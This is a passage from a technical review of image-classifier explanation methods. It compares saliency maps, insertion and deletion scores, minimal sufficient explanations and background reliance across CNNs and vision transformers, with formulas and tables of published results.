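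Each mask starts as a 7×7 grid of zeros and ones. The method enlarges the grid smoothly to avoid sharp edges, then shifts it by a random number of pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, so one map requires thousands of passes through the network, and the map can still be noisy.

RISE works on both CNNs and ViTs, and its maps are class-specific. But a network that stays accurate when parts of the image are missing, as the DeiT models do, will still give the class a high score under most masks, which could give its maps less contrast.

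### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced two scores for judging a map. The deletion score removes pixels, starting with those the map ranks highest, and plots the network's confidence against the share removed. Confidence drops early if the map is good, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

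Petsiuk and colleagues used a different background for each score. The insertion test restores pixels onto a blurred canvas, which produces fewer false edges than a plain one, where an oval region could look like a balloon. The deletion test replaces pixels with a constant value, because blurring a small region would leave enough information for a good classifier to fill in what is missing.

For a curve with $T$ steps, the area is

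$$\text{insertion}=\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[f_c(I_t)+f_c(I_{t+1})\big]$$

where $I_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $f_c$ is the confidence in class $c$. Here are invented values for two maps of the same image:

| Share of pixels restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, map A | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Confidence, map B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

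With four steps, map A scores (0.60 + 1.35 + 1.65 + 1.75) / 8 = 0.67. Map B scores (0.15 + 0.35 + 0.85 + 1.50) / 8 = 0.36. Both curves start and end at the same confidence, so the difference comes entirely from the order of the pixels.

On ImageNet photographs, RISE scored better than Grad-CAM for both ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For ResNet-50, its insertion score was 0.727 against 0.677, and its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.108 against 0.123. For VGG-16, its insertion score was 0.666 against 0.615. RISE has an advantage in this comparison because both the method and the scores are based on the network's confidence when parts of the image are hidden.

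The scores also depend on the network. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute ResNet-50's higher insertion scores to the fact that it is the better classifier. In their 2022 comparison of CNNs and transformers, Jiang and colleagues therefore rescale each score $s$ to $(s-b)/(t-b)$, where $t$ is the network's average confidence on the original images and $b$ is its average confidence on fully blurred ones. If $t$ were 0.90 and $b$ were 0.05, map A's score of 0.67 would become (0.67 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.73.

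### Optimised masks

Another way to find important regions is to search for them. iGOS++ adjusts a mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1, until hiding the marked region lowers the network's confidence and showing only that region keeps it high. In simplified form, it minimises

$$f_c\big(I\odot(1-m)+\tilde{I}\odot m\big)-f_c\big(I\odot m+\tilde{I}\odot(1-m)\big)+\lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1+\lambda_2S(m)$$

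where $\tilde{I}$ is a baseline such as a blurred copy of the image. The first term is the confidence with the marked region hidden, and the second is the confidence with everything else hidden. The third term keeps the region small, and $S(m)$ penalises ragged masks. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of these penalties.

The search can get stuck on a mask that no small adjustment improves. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019), which introduced the forerunner I-GOS, replaces the ordinary gradient with integrated gradients because they are more likely to point towards the best mask overall. A mask may also lower confidence by creating misleading patterns instead of hiding evidence. Jiang and colleagues mention adding noise during the search as one precaution.

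*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) compares iGOS++ with I-GOS and older methods such as Grad-CAM, and reports that iGOS++ raised the insertion score from 66% to 73% for 7×7 masks and from 59% to 72% for 28×28 and 224×224 masks. Much of this gain is expected, because the second term of the method's objective rewards almost exactly what the insertion score measures. iGOS++ needs gradients with respect to the mask, which both CNNs and ViTs provide. Its maps are class-specific.

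### Relevance propagation through a transformer

Relevance propagation starts at the output, with a relevance of 1 for the class to be explained and 0 for all others, and works back to the input. At each layer, a unit's relevance $R_i$ passes to its inputs $x_j$ in proportion to what they contributed. Chefer and colleagues count only the positive contributions:

$$R_j=\sum_{i}\frac{(x_jw_{ji})^+}{\sum_{j'}(x_{j'}w_{j'i})^+}\,R_i$$

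where $w_{ji}$ is the weight from input $j$ to unit $i$, and the plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero. If three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2 to a unit with relevance 1, they receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The total stays the same.

Two operations in transformers cause problems for this way of dividing relevance. A residual connection adds two values, which may be large and nearly cancel out. If 100 and −99 add up to 1, a proportional split of a relevance of 1 assigns them 100 and −99. Attention multiplies two matrices that both depend on the image, and passing relevance to both doubles the total. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the two sides so that their shares are proportional to the absolute values of their totals and add up to the original relevance. In the example, the two sides would receive 0.503 and 0.497.

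The method then combines the relevance of each attention weight with its gradient, and multiplies the layers together as rollout does:

$$\bar{A}^{(l)}=I+\mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(l)}\odot R^{(l)}\big)^+,\qquad C=\bar{A}^{(L)}\cdots\bar{A}^{(1)}$$

Here $\nabla A^{(l)}$ holds the gradients of the class score with respect to the attention weights in layer $l$, $R^{(l)}$ holds the relevances of those weights, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over the heads. The class token's row of $C$ becomes the map. The map is specific to one class because the relevances and gradients both start from that class.

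Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on a ViT-Base with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They blacked out pixels in order of their values in the map and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They also compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in 4,276 images.

| Method | Highest-ranked pixels removed first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked pixels removed first (higher is better) | Overlap with the outlines |
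|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37% |
| Attention rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42% |
| Grad-CAM, adapted | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95% |

Rollout came close to the new method in both removal tests even though it ignores the class. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map of whatever the network attends to is often good enough. The class matters more when a picture contains several objects. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes an example with two dogs, where the network predicts only one of them. Rollout and Grad-CAM highlight both dogs, while the relevance map highlights only the predicted one.

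However, a map that starts from a class isn't always specific to that class. Chefer and colleagues found that an older form of relevance propagation gave almost the same results for the predicted class as for the correct one.

Multiplying across layers adds little, since the combination of gradient and relevance still scored 18.01 and 52.43 in the removal tests when it used only the last attention layer. A simpler successor, TMME, drops the relevance and multiplies the attention weights by their gradients before the rollout. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023) compared TMME with Grad-CAM on a ViT that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. On one of three image sets, removing the highest-ranked patches first gave an area of 0.04 for TMME and 0.12 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better, and TMME also did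 better on the other two. Grad-CAM performs poorly on ViTs in both studies, which is a problem for any comparison that applies it to both families.

### Filtering the attention heads

A recent method returns to attention alone. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, argue that rollout loses information when it averages the heads, because a head with a flat pattern dilutes one with a clear pattern. Their method, RFEM, computes a separate rollout for each head and then keeps only unusually high values:

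$$F_h(i,j)=\mathbb{1}\left[\frac{R_h(i,j)-\mu_h}{\sigma_h}\ge K\right]$$

The filtered value $F_h$ is 1 where the condition in brackets holds and 0 elsewhere. $R_h$ is the rollout of head $h$, $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of its values, and $K$ sets how strict the filter is. The final map is the sum of the filtered heads, each weighted by the largest value in its rollout. Like ordinary rollout, this map does not depend on the chosen class. A second version, RFEM-Class, multiplies the attention weights by their gradients for the chosen class before the rollout.

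Ayyar and colleagues tested both versions on a ViT with 16-pixel patches. The table shows their results on MexCulture, a set of photographs of Mexican buildings:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFEM-Class | 0.878 | 0.282 | 0.030 |
| RFEM | 0.867 | 0.323 | 0.012 |
| Attention rollout | 0.848 | 0.345 | 0.011 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted | 0.820 | 0.414 | 0.032 |

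The RFEM-Class maps also correlated more strongly than the rollout maps with records of where people looked (0.489 against 0.410). But on photographs with several objects, all seven methods had insertion scores between 0.515 and 0.518, so the test couldn't separate them.

On 5,000 ImageNet images, Ayyar and colleagues compared the effect of removing the least relevant pixels first with the effect of removing the most relevant first. AttnLRP, a 2024 relevance method with its own rules for attention layers, had the largest difference, 8.69. RFEM-Class followed with 8.33 and RFEM with 8.05, while random maps scored 0.02. The filter therefore improves on rollout and takes almost no extra time, but AttnLRP is more faithful on the standard image set.

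The separate rollouts are also hard to justify. RFEM multiplies head 1 of the first layer by head 1 of the second, and so on. But the heads are numbered arbitrarily, and each layer mixes the results of all its heads before the next layer begins. Abnar and Zuidema had already warned that an analysis of single heads must account for this mixing. Pairing the heads at random and repeating the test would show whether the numbering matters.

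### Resolution

The table gives the native resolution of each method for a 224×224 image, before any enlargement. The figures for ViTs assume 16-pixel patches.

| Method | CNN | ViT | Class-specific | Native resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | yes | yes | barely, in practice | 224×224 |
| Grad-CAM | yes | adapted | yes | 7×7 (last ResNet stage), 14×14 (ViT) |
| Attention rollout | no | yes | no | 14×14 |
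| Relevance propagation (Chefer) | no | yes | yes | 14×14 |
| RFEM | no | yes | no | 14×14 |
| RFEM-Class | no | yes | yes | 14×14 |
| RISE | yes | yes | yes | 7×7 masks, randomly shifted |
| iGOS++ | yes | yes | yes | adjustable, from 7×7 to 224×224 |

Resolution can change what a map appears to show. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a CNN trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Grad-CAM's coarse maps highlighted only the general chest area. High-resolution maps from iGOS++ showed that the network sometimes relied on printed characters in the image.

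Each cell of a ResNet's Grad-CAM map covers 32×32 pixels, the area of four ViT patches. If both networks relied on a cat's ear, the ViT's map might highlight the ear and the ResNet's map half the head. Averaging the ViT's patches in groups of four would give both maps the same grid, but the ViT's map would still combine attention weights, while the ResNet's would combine feature values. RISE and iGOS++ avoid both problems because they can apply the same calculation at the same resolution to either network.

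## Do the two families base their decisions on the same regions?

A saliency map ranks an image's regions in a single order, so it can't show that a network might recognise a cat from either its head alone or its body alone. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang and colleagues therefore tested 13 CNNs and transformers by looking for many different small sets of patches that were each enough for a confident prediction. The networks differed greatly, but normalisation and distillation explained more of the difference than attention did.

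### Sets of patches that are enough

For each of the first 5,000 ImageNet validation images, the researchers tested sets of patches from a 7×7 grid and blurred the rest. Let $f_c(N)$ be the network's confidence in class $c$ when only the set $N$ is visible, where $c$ is the class it predicts for the full image $I$. The set is a minimal sufficient explanation if

$$f_c(N)\ge 0.9\,f_c(I)\quad\text{and}\quad \max_{n\subset N} f_c(n)<0.9\,f_c(I)$$

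The first condition means that the set yields at least 90% of the full image's confidence. The second means that no smaller set inside it does.

There are about 86 million ways to choose seven patches out of 49, so testing them all is impractical. The researchers instead used a beam search that pursued only the five most promising combinations at each step, so it could have missed some explanations.

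They then examined how quickly confidence falls when an explanation loses patches. They removed patches from each explanation one at a time, for as long as the network kept at least half the confidence it had on the full image. The smaller sets of patches that meet this threshold are called sub-explanations.

### Compositional and disjunctive behaviour

Suppose a photograph of a cat has four informative patches, showing an ear, the eyes, the flank and the tail. In network A, each patch contributes a quarter of the full image's confidence. Only all four together reach 90%, so they form the network's only explanation. The four sets of three patches each give 75% and the six sets of two each give 50%, which makes ten sub-explanations.

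Network B reaches 95% with either the ear and eyes or the flank and tail. Without a complete pair, it reaches only 10%. It has two explanations of two patches each and no sub-explanations.

Jiang and colleagues call network A's behaviour compositional and network B's disjunctive. Both tolerate missing evidence, but in different ways. If a branch hides the ear, A falls to 75% while B stays at 95%, because the flank and tail are still visible. If the branch hides both the ear and the tail, A falls to 50% and B to 10%.

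Compositional behaviour doesn't imply that a network uses global shape. Network A only adds up evidence from four patches, much as a BagNet does, and could give the same answer if the patches were rearranged. Network B might need the ear to be above the eyes, or it might just need two textures to occur together. The counts describe only how a network combines evidence from different regions.

### How many explanations does each network have?

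The table gives averages per image. The last two columns count the sub-explanations that keep at least 80% and at least 50% of the full image's confidence.

| Network | Type | Explanations | Patches in each | Sub-explanations, 80% | Sub-explanations, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | older CNN | 6.9 | 7.2 | 27 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | older CNN | 6.8 | 7.3 | 54 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C1 | newer CNN | 9.5 | 6.4 | 194 | 592 |
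| ResNet50-C2 | newer CNN | 11.0 | 5.9 | 89 | 569 |
| ResNet50-D | newer CNN | 9.9 | 6.0 | 147 | 332 |
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN | 10.3 | 6.1 | 980 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 222 | 7,268 |
| Nest-T | transformer | 7.2 | 8.8 | 432 | 6,006 |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 72 | 2,408 |
| PiT-S | transformer | 7.9 | 7.5 | 131 | 3,862 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | transformer | 10.2 | 5.8 | 58 | 468 |
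| PiT-S, distilled | transformer | 10.1 | 5.9 | 49 | 334 |
| LeViT-256, distilled | transformer | 12.6 | 5.5 | 55 | 254 |

At the 50% threshold, ConvNeXt-T and the transformers without distillation have thousands of sub-explanations, while the other networks have hundreds. Distillation from a CNN reduced DeiT-S's count from 2,408 to 468, even though the distilled model still uses attention.

Jiang and colleagues write that most CNNs have more and smaller explanations than transformers. This is true of the three newer ResNet50s, but the older VGG19 and original ResNet50 have slightly fewer explanations per image than any of the undistilled transformers, and their explanations are only slightly smaller. The newer ResNet50s' extra explanations come from a different training recipe, so having many alternative explanations isn't a general property of CNNs.

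The averages may also be unrepresentative of a typical image. An explanation with eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets, so nine such explanations could have at most about 2,300 sub-explanations. Swin-T's average is more than three times that. Much of it probably comes from a minority of images with far larger explanations, because each additional patch doubles the number of subsets. Or the procedure may have counted the same subset several times when it removed patches in a different order. Medians would show how much the networks differ on typical images. Jiang and colleagues note that on many images all the networks rely on similar regions.

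The ranking also depends on the threshold. At 80%, DeiT-S has fewer sub-explanations than any of the newer ResNet50s. The background affects the counts too. With grey in place of blur, the count at the 50% threshold fell to 1,374 for Swin-T and 769 for ConvNeXt-T, but only to 234 for ResNet50.

Chance differences between training runs can't explain the gap. Jiang and colleagues trained several networks three times each, from different random starting points. Swin-T averaged 6,349 sub-explanations with a standard deviation of 488, and DeiT-S averaged 3,731 with a standard deviation of 1,257. A newer ResNet50 averaged 214 and the distilled DeiT-S averaged 432, both with standard deviations below 70.

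### Normalisation matters more than attention

ConvNeXt has no attention, so something else must account for its 5,360 sub-explanations. To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues changed ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T one design feature at a time and retrained them. They first reduced the area over which positions mix, using 3×3 filters instead of 7×7 in ConvNeXt and 4×4 windows instead of 7×7 in the first two stages of Swin. They then replaced layer normalisation with either batch normalisation or group normalisation, which rescales several feature maps together within one image.

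| Version | Sub-explanations, ConvNeXt-T | Sub-explanations, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| original, layer normalisation | 5,360 | 7,268 |
| smaller area, layer normalisation | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| smaller area, group normalisation | 7,477 | 7,039 |
| smaller area, batch normalisation | 673 | 943 |

Reducing the area lowered both counts by about 40%. Switching from layer to batch normalisation then lowered them by another 78%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

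Attention cannot be the sole explanation for compositional behaviour, because ConvNeXt behaves compositionally without it and Swin largely stops doing so when it uses batch normalisation. With the same normalisation and a reduced area, the two designs differ by a factor of at most 1.4, while switching from layer to batch normalisation alone accounts for a factor of about 4.5. The usual comparison of a ResNet with a transformer therefore mixes the effects of attention and normalisation. Training a ResNet50 with layer normalisation would test whether an ordinary CNN also becomes compositional.

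Jiang and colleagues suggest that, because batch normalisation treats each feature map separately, a few very strong maps may dominate the prediction. Confidence would then collapse when the patches those maps respond to disappear. In the last part of both networks, the strongest maps did stand out more with batch normalisation. Weakening those maps directly would show whether they cause the collapse.

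The paper also says that batch normalisation leads to more explanations with fewer patches, but for ConvNeXt this holds only in comparison with group normalisation. The variant with batch normalisation averaged 9.3 explanations of 6.5 patches, almost the same as the variant with layer normalisation, while the variant with group normalisation averaged 6.6 explanations of 8.0 patches. So compared with layer normalisation, batch normalisation made ConvNeXt's explanations more fragile without giving it more of them.

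### Testing one network with another's map

Two networks can have the same number of explanations and still rely on different parts of the picture. To compare these regions, Jiang and colleagues developed cross-testing. They used iGOS++ to make a map for one network, revealed the pixels to a second network in the map's order, and calculated the second network's insertion score. If both networks rely on the same regions, the second network's confidence should rise early.

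The table shows the scores for five networks, rescaled for each network's usual confidence. Each row corresponds to the source of a map, and each column corresponds to the network that received the partly revealed images.

| Map from | VGG19 | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.944 | 0.880 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.853 |
| ResNet50 | 0.863 | 0.926 | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.854 |
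| ConvNeXt-T | 0.651 | 0.719 | 0.947 | 0.749 | 0.789 |
| Swin-T | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.796 | 0.943 | 0.848 |
| DeiT-S | 0.699 | 0.758 | 0.783 | 0.788 | 1.008 |

A score above 1 is possible because a network can be more confident in a partly blurred image than in the full one.

Jiang and colleagues used the scores to place 19 networks on a two-dimensional plot, where similar networks lie close together. They found rough clusters of older CNNs, newer CNNs, ConvNeXts, undistilled transformers and distilled transformers. Distillation moved transformers closer to the CNNs. The ConvNeXt and Swin variants with batch normalisation stayed in the same clusters as the original designs. Normalisation therefore seems to affect how a network combines regions more than which regions it uses.

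Maps from the older CNNs work well for every network, but maps from ConvNeXt-T work poorly for the older CNNs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the older CNNs use fewer features, mostly a subset of those that newer networks use. Suppose an old network relies on a cat's face and a newer one on the face and paws. The old network's map reveals the face first, which helps both networks. The newer network's map divides the early pixels between face and paws, so the whole face, which the old network relies on, appears later.

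But the transformers also score lower with ConvNeXt-T's maps than with VGG19's. Even ConvNeXt-T scored higher with VGG19's map (0.823) than with maps from its own three variants (0.797 to 0.801). This suggests that some maps work better for networks in general, regardless of which regions those networks share.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with Score-CAM, which weights feature maps by their effect on the class score. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.748 with ResNet50's map but only 0.632 with its own. ConvNeXt-T can hardly rely more on ResNet50's regions than on its own, so its Score-CAM map must be poor. A low cross-test score can therefore mean either that two networks use different regions or that the map is bad.

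Maps don't transfer perfectly even between copies of one network. When Jiang and colleagues cross-tested Swin-T models trained from different random starting points, the average score was 0.869. The original Swin-T scored 0.943 with its own map and 0.818 with ResNet50's, so more than half of that drop also occurs between copies of the same architecture. The clusters suggest that design and training influence which regions a network uses, but the individual scores overstate the difference between families.

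The researchers also averaged the predictions of ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and a newer ResNet50. The combination reached 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.1% for the best of the three. They see this as a sign that the families use different features. Averaging several models of the same architecture often raises accuracy too, so a combination of three ConvNeXts would be a useful comparison.

### With the object or the background hidden

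Ghiasi and colleagues tested whether the shared regions lie on the object or around it, which cross-testing doesn't reveal. They used the rectangular boxes that mark the objects in many ImageNet photographs, and masked either everything outside the box or everything inside it. The table gives retained accuracy, first counting an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's top five guesses, then only if it is the top guess.

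| Network | Object only, top five | Background only, top five | Background only, first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 93.9% | 28.1% | 15.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.6% | 31.6% | 17.0% |
| ViT-L/32 | 93.9% | 31.1% | 17.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 96.2% | 33.7% | 19.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.7% | 18.7% | 9.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 90.7% | 19.7% | 8.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.8% | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.6% | 17.5% | 9.7% |

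The ViTs did better than the CNNs when either the object or the background was missing. These results are compatible, because a network can use the background well when nothing else is shown and still not need it when the object is visible. Ghiasi and colleagues also found a unit in ViT-B/16 that responds to grass and snow around a wolf but not to the wolf itself.

The boxes don't separate object and background cleanly. A box around a wolf includes some of the snow at its feet, and Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that ViTs may benefit from this leftover background. A masked box also reveals the object's approximate size and proportions. Part of the ViTs' lead may come from coping better with blacked-out areas in general, rather than from how they use objects or backgrounds.

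The photographs also came from ImageNet's training set, so a network that had memorised a photograph's background could name the missing animal. Large ViTs may memorise more than small CNNs do. Repeating the test on validation images would remove this advantage.

### Noise on the object or around it

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, used exact outlines instead of boxes. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, with a hand-drawn outline of each object. They added random noise either to the object or to its surroundings and measured accuracy each time. They kept each network's pretrained weights and added a new linear classifier for the ten classes.

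Some networks tolerate noise anywhere better than others do, so the researchers defined relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) to adjust for this:

$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

Here $a_{bg}$ is accuracy with noise in the background, $a_{fg}$ is accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar a$ is their average. A positive RFS means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise in the background does. Suppose a network scores 90% with background noise and 70% with object noise. The average is 80%, and the largest gap possible at that average is 40 points (100% against 60%). The actual gap is 20 points, so the RFS is 0.5. A network with scores of 60% and 40% has the same gap but an RFS of only 0.2, because at an average of 50% the gap could be as large as 100 points.

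At low noise levels, transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets. As the noise increased, RFS rose in the transformers and stayed mostly stable in the ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers shift their attention away from damaged regions. But RFS is hard to interpret at low noise, because accurate networks make so few mistakes that a small change in accuracy can change the score a lot. For example, RFS is 0.33 when the two accuracies are 99% and 98%, but 0.20 when they are 99% and 98.5%.

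Training also had a large effect. DeiTs had a much lower RFS than ViTs, although both are plain transformers. The researchers suspect that DeiT's stronger augmentation is the cause, but the ViTs had also trained on ImageNet-21k, and the DeiTs only on standard ImageNet. Contrastively trained networks generally had a lower RFS in both families, and adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest of all. In some classes, such as ships, background noise often did more harm than noise on the object.

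The transformers did well when the background was replaced with plain grey, while SimCLR and the adversarially trained ResNets lost the most accuracy. After the final classifier was refitted on grey-background images, only the transformers classified such images without losing accuracy. This agrees with the results of Ghiasi and colleagues for images that show only the object, and it has the same limitation, because tolerance of large uniform areas would also produce this result.

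Moayeri and colleagues then made Grad-CAM maps for the same networks and measured how much the highlighted area overlapped the object. The average overlap was similar across networks, even though their sensitivity to the noise had differed greatly.

### Newer tests of background reliance

Networks rely on backgrounds partly because doing so helps them classify ImageNet images. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that ImageNet over-represents large objects near the centre, and that the strength of misleading background cues varies with the object's size and position. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds at varying sizes and positions during training, which substantially reduced the networks' reliance on the background.

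ImageNet accuracy rose by 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points in three ViTs and by 0.5 to 1.0 in two ResNets. The gain also depended on the rest of the training recipe. ViT-B gained 3.5 points with one recipe but nothing with the stronger DeiT recipe. Nauen and colleagues conclude that strong augmentation already gives smaller models all the improvement they can get.

Other recent studies use ImageNet-9, a test with nine broad classes. One version pastes each object onto a background from its own class, and another onto a background from a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two shows how much a network depends on a matching background. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found that ViTs with advanced pretraining, such as DINOv2, depended more on the background by this measure than CNNs and ViTs trained only on standard ImageNet.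 Such pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee less reliance on the background, even though DINOv2 did far better than ordinary networks at recognising the arrangement of parts.

The training objective can also matter when the architecture stays the same, but the effect isn't always as large as the one Moayeri and colleagues saw. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ways of training the same ViT-B/16 on the same captioned images. When objects were moved from their original photographs to random backgrounds, accuracy fell by similar amounts for all three (17.2, 18.1 and 18.7 percentage points).

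Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested 40 classifiers, including CNNs, ViTs and hybrids, on objects pasted onto new backgrounds. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest combination of eight objects and eight backgrounds, which included airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Li then tested classifiers from the other half on new photographs. Among the 14 whose accuracy hardly changed because of the pasting itself, average accuracy was 43.7% on the hardest combination and 50.3% on random ones.

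Of the 20 classifiers in this second half, the 15 trained only on standard ImageNet lost 7.2 points compared with the average over all combinations, and the 5 trained with additional data lost 4.6. So extra data was associated with less dependence on the background here, unlike in the comparison with DINOv2. Classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to lose less. Because classifiers trained on more data tend to be more accurate, we can't tell from Li's groups whether the data or the accuracy is responsible for the smaller loss.

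Direct comparisons of architectures give mixed results. *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (2025), a study of animal behaviour in wildlife videos, measured reliance on the background by dividing each network's performance on background-only videos by its performance on videos that contained animals. This ratio was about 30% lower for a video transformer, MViT-V2, than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but only about 13% lower than for a ResNet-50 adapted to video. Much of the transformer's advantage over the ordinary ResNet-50 may therefore come from processing several frames together.

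*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) applied the same training method to a ResNet-50 and a ViT and tested them on Waterbirds, a set of images in which most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land. The ViT had slightly higher overall accuracy but slightly lower accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background. The researchers adapted the training settings to the ViT by general rules and didn't tune them further, so such small differences don't show that either architecture relies less on the background.

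## Whose saliency maps agree better with human judgement?

Neither family's maps agree better with human judgement overall. Some comparisons favour transformers and others favour CNNs, depending on how the researchers made the maps and which human data they used. More accurate networks agreed better with people in one study and worse in another. The clearest changes in agreement came from training the same architecture differently.

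### Radiologists' annotations

In January 2026, Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle published *Is our attention misplaced?*, whose results favour transformers. They compared maps from a ResNet50 and a Base-size ViT with the regions that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays and mammograms. The networks only had to separate healthy images from diseased ones. In the table, sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the network classified correctly, and specificity is the same share for healthy images.

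| Images | Network | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | ResNet50 | 70.4% | 78.61% | 66.30% | 88.07% |
| Chest X-rays | ViT | 77.4% | 61.32% | 84.83% | 94.72% |
| Mammograms | ResNet50 | 90.26% | 90.66% | 89.93% | 94.85% |
| Mammograms | ViT | 95.53% | 96.00% | 95.02% | 96.96% |

To compute agreement, the researchers turned each saliency map into a mask by marking every pixel with a value above 0.5. They then counted the pixels on which this mask matched the radiologists' mask:

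$$\text{agreement}=\frac{n_{11}+n_{00}}{n}$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of pixels marked in both masks, $n_{00}$ the number marked in neither, and $n$ the number of pixels in the image.

Unmarked background inflates pixel-by-pixel agreement. Suppose a radiologist marks 5% of an image. A map that marks nothing matches the radiologist's marking on 95% of the pixels. A map that covers the whole diseased area plus another 10% of the image matches on only 90%, although it is far more useful. A stricter measure, intersection over union (IoU), divides the area marked by both the map and the radiologist by the area marked by either. The empty map scores 0 and the useful one scores 5/15 = 0.33.

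Healthy images make the problem worse, because they have no marked regions and an empty map scores 100% on them. The accuracies in the table imply that about two thirds of the chest X-rays in the test were healthy. An empty map would match the ViT's 94.72% if the radiologists' boxes covered about 16% of the average diseased X-ray, and score higher if they covered less. Zhu and colleagues report no score for an empty map, so the high percentages don't show that either network found the disease. The ViT could have scored higher only because its masks covered less of each image.

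The maps also came from different methods. For the ResNet50, the researchers covered parts of the image with a grey square and recorded how the output changed. For the ViT, they used attention rollout, whose scores add up to one over all tokens, so without rescaling at most one patch could exceed 0.5. The article doesn't mention rescaling. Even with it, a cut-off of 0.5 could mark much larger areas for one method than for the other.

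The training differed too. The ResNet50 kept its ImageNet weights, and the researchers trained only a new classification layer. The ViT first learned to reconstruct partly hidden medical images from the same collection, then trained further on the classification task. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have contributed to the results, but they wanted to train each network in the usual way for its type.

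The ViT's higher accuracy might also explain the gap in agreement, but this explanation is weak for the chest X-rays. On these images, the ViT missed more cases of disease than the ResNet50 but raised fewer false alarms, which helped its accuracy because most of the images were healthy. The average of sensitivity and specificity was almost the same for both networks (73.1% for the ViT and 72.5% for the ResNet50), yet the chest X-rays had the larger gap in agreement.

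### Radiologists' ratings

In the 2023 study of collapsed lungs by Wollek and colleagues, radiologists rated attention-based maps useful in 47% of cases and Grad-CAM maps in 39%. Both kinds of map came from the same ViT, so the ratings compare two saliency methods, not a transformer with a CNN. The study also included a CNN, DenseNet-121, but compared it with the ViT only on classification.

Three radiologists, two of them still in training, examined 160 X-rays. For each one they first saw the image with the ViT's prediction, and then a saliency map. Seventy X-rays came with an attention-based map, 70 with a Grad-CAM map, and the other 20 with artificial or random maps as controls. The table counts the votes for "useful":

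| The ViT's prediction | Attention-based map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| correctly found a collapsed lung | 47 of 90 | 46 of 90 |
| correctly found none | 11 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| missed a collapsed lung | 22 of 45 | 15 of 45 |
| false alarm | 19 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| all | 99 of 210 | 82 of 210 |

Almost the whole difference comes from images that the ViT got wrong. When it correctly found a collapsed lung, the two methods did equally well. The overall difference is also small for a study of this size. A simple test would give p = 0.09 even if all 420 votes were independent, which they aren't, because the same three people rated every map. Wollek and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory and don't claim statistical significance.

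Usefulness also differs from agreement. Some control maps were based on the true outline of the collapsed lung, yet the radiologists found these useful in only 19 of 30 votes when the ViT's prediction was correct. The maps changed few diagnoses. The radiologists recognised a collapsed lung in 83 of 135 readings before seeing the attention-based maps and in 86 with them, while Grad-CAM brought no improvement.

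The study also measured agreement directly on three data sets, as the share of the highlighted area that lay inside the annotated region, averaged over many cut-offs. The attention-based maps scored 0.16, 0.26 and 0.33, while the Grad-CAM maps scored 0.11, 0.14 and 0.22. Changing the method raised agreement by about half or more on the same network, so using different methods for a CNN and a ViT could by itself produce a gap this large.

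### Two methods on the same four networks

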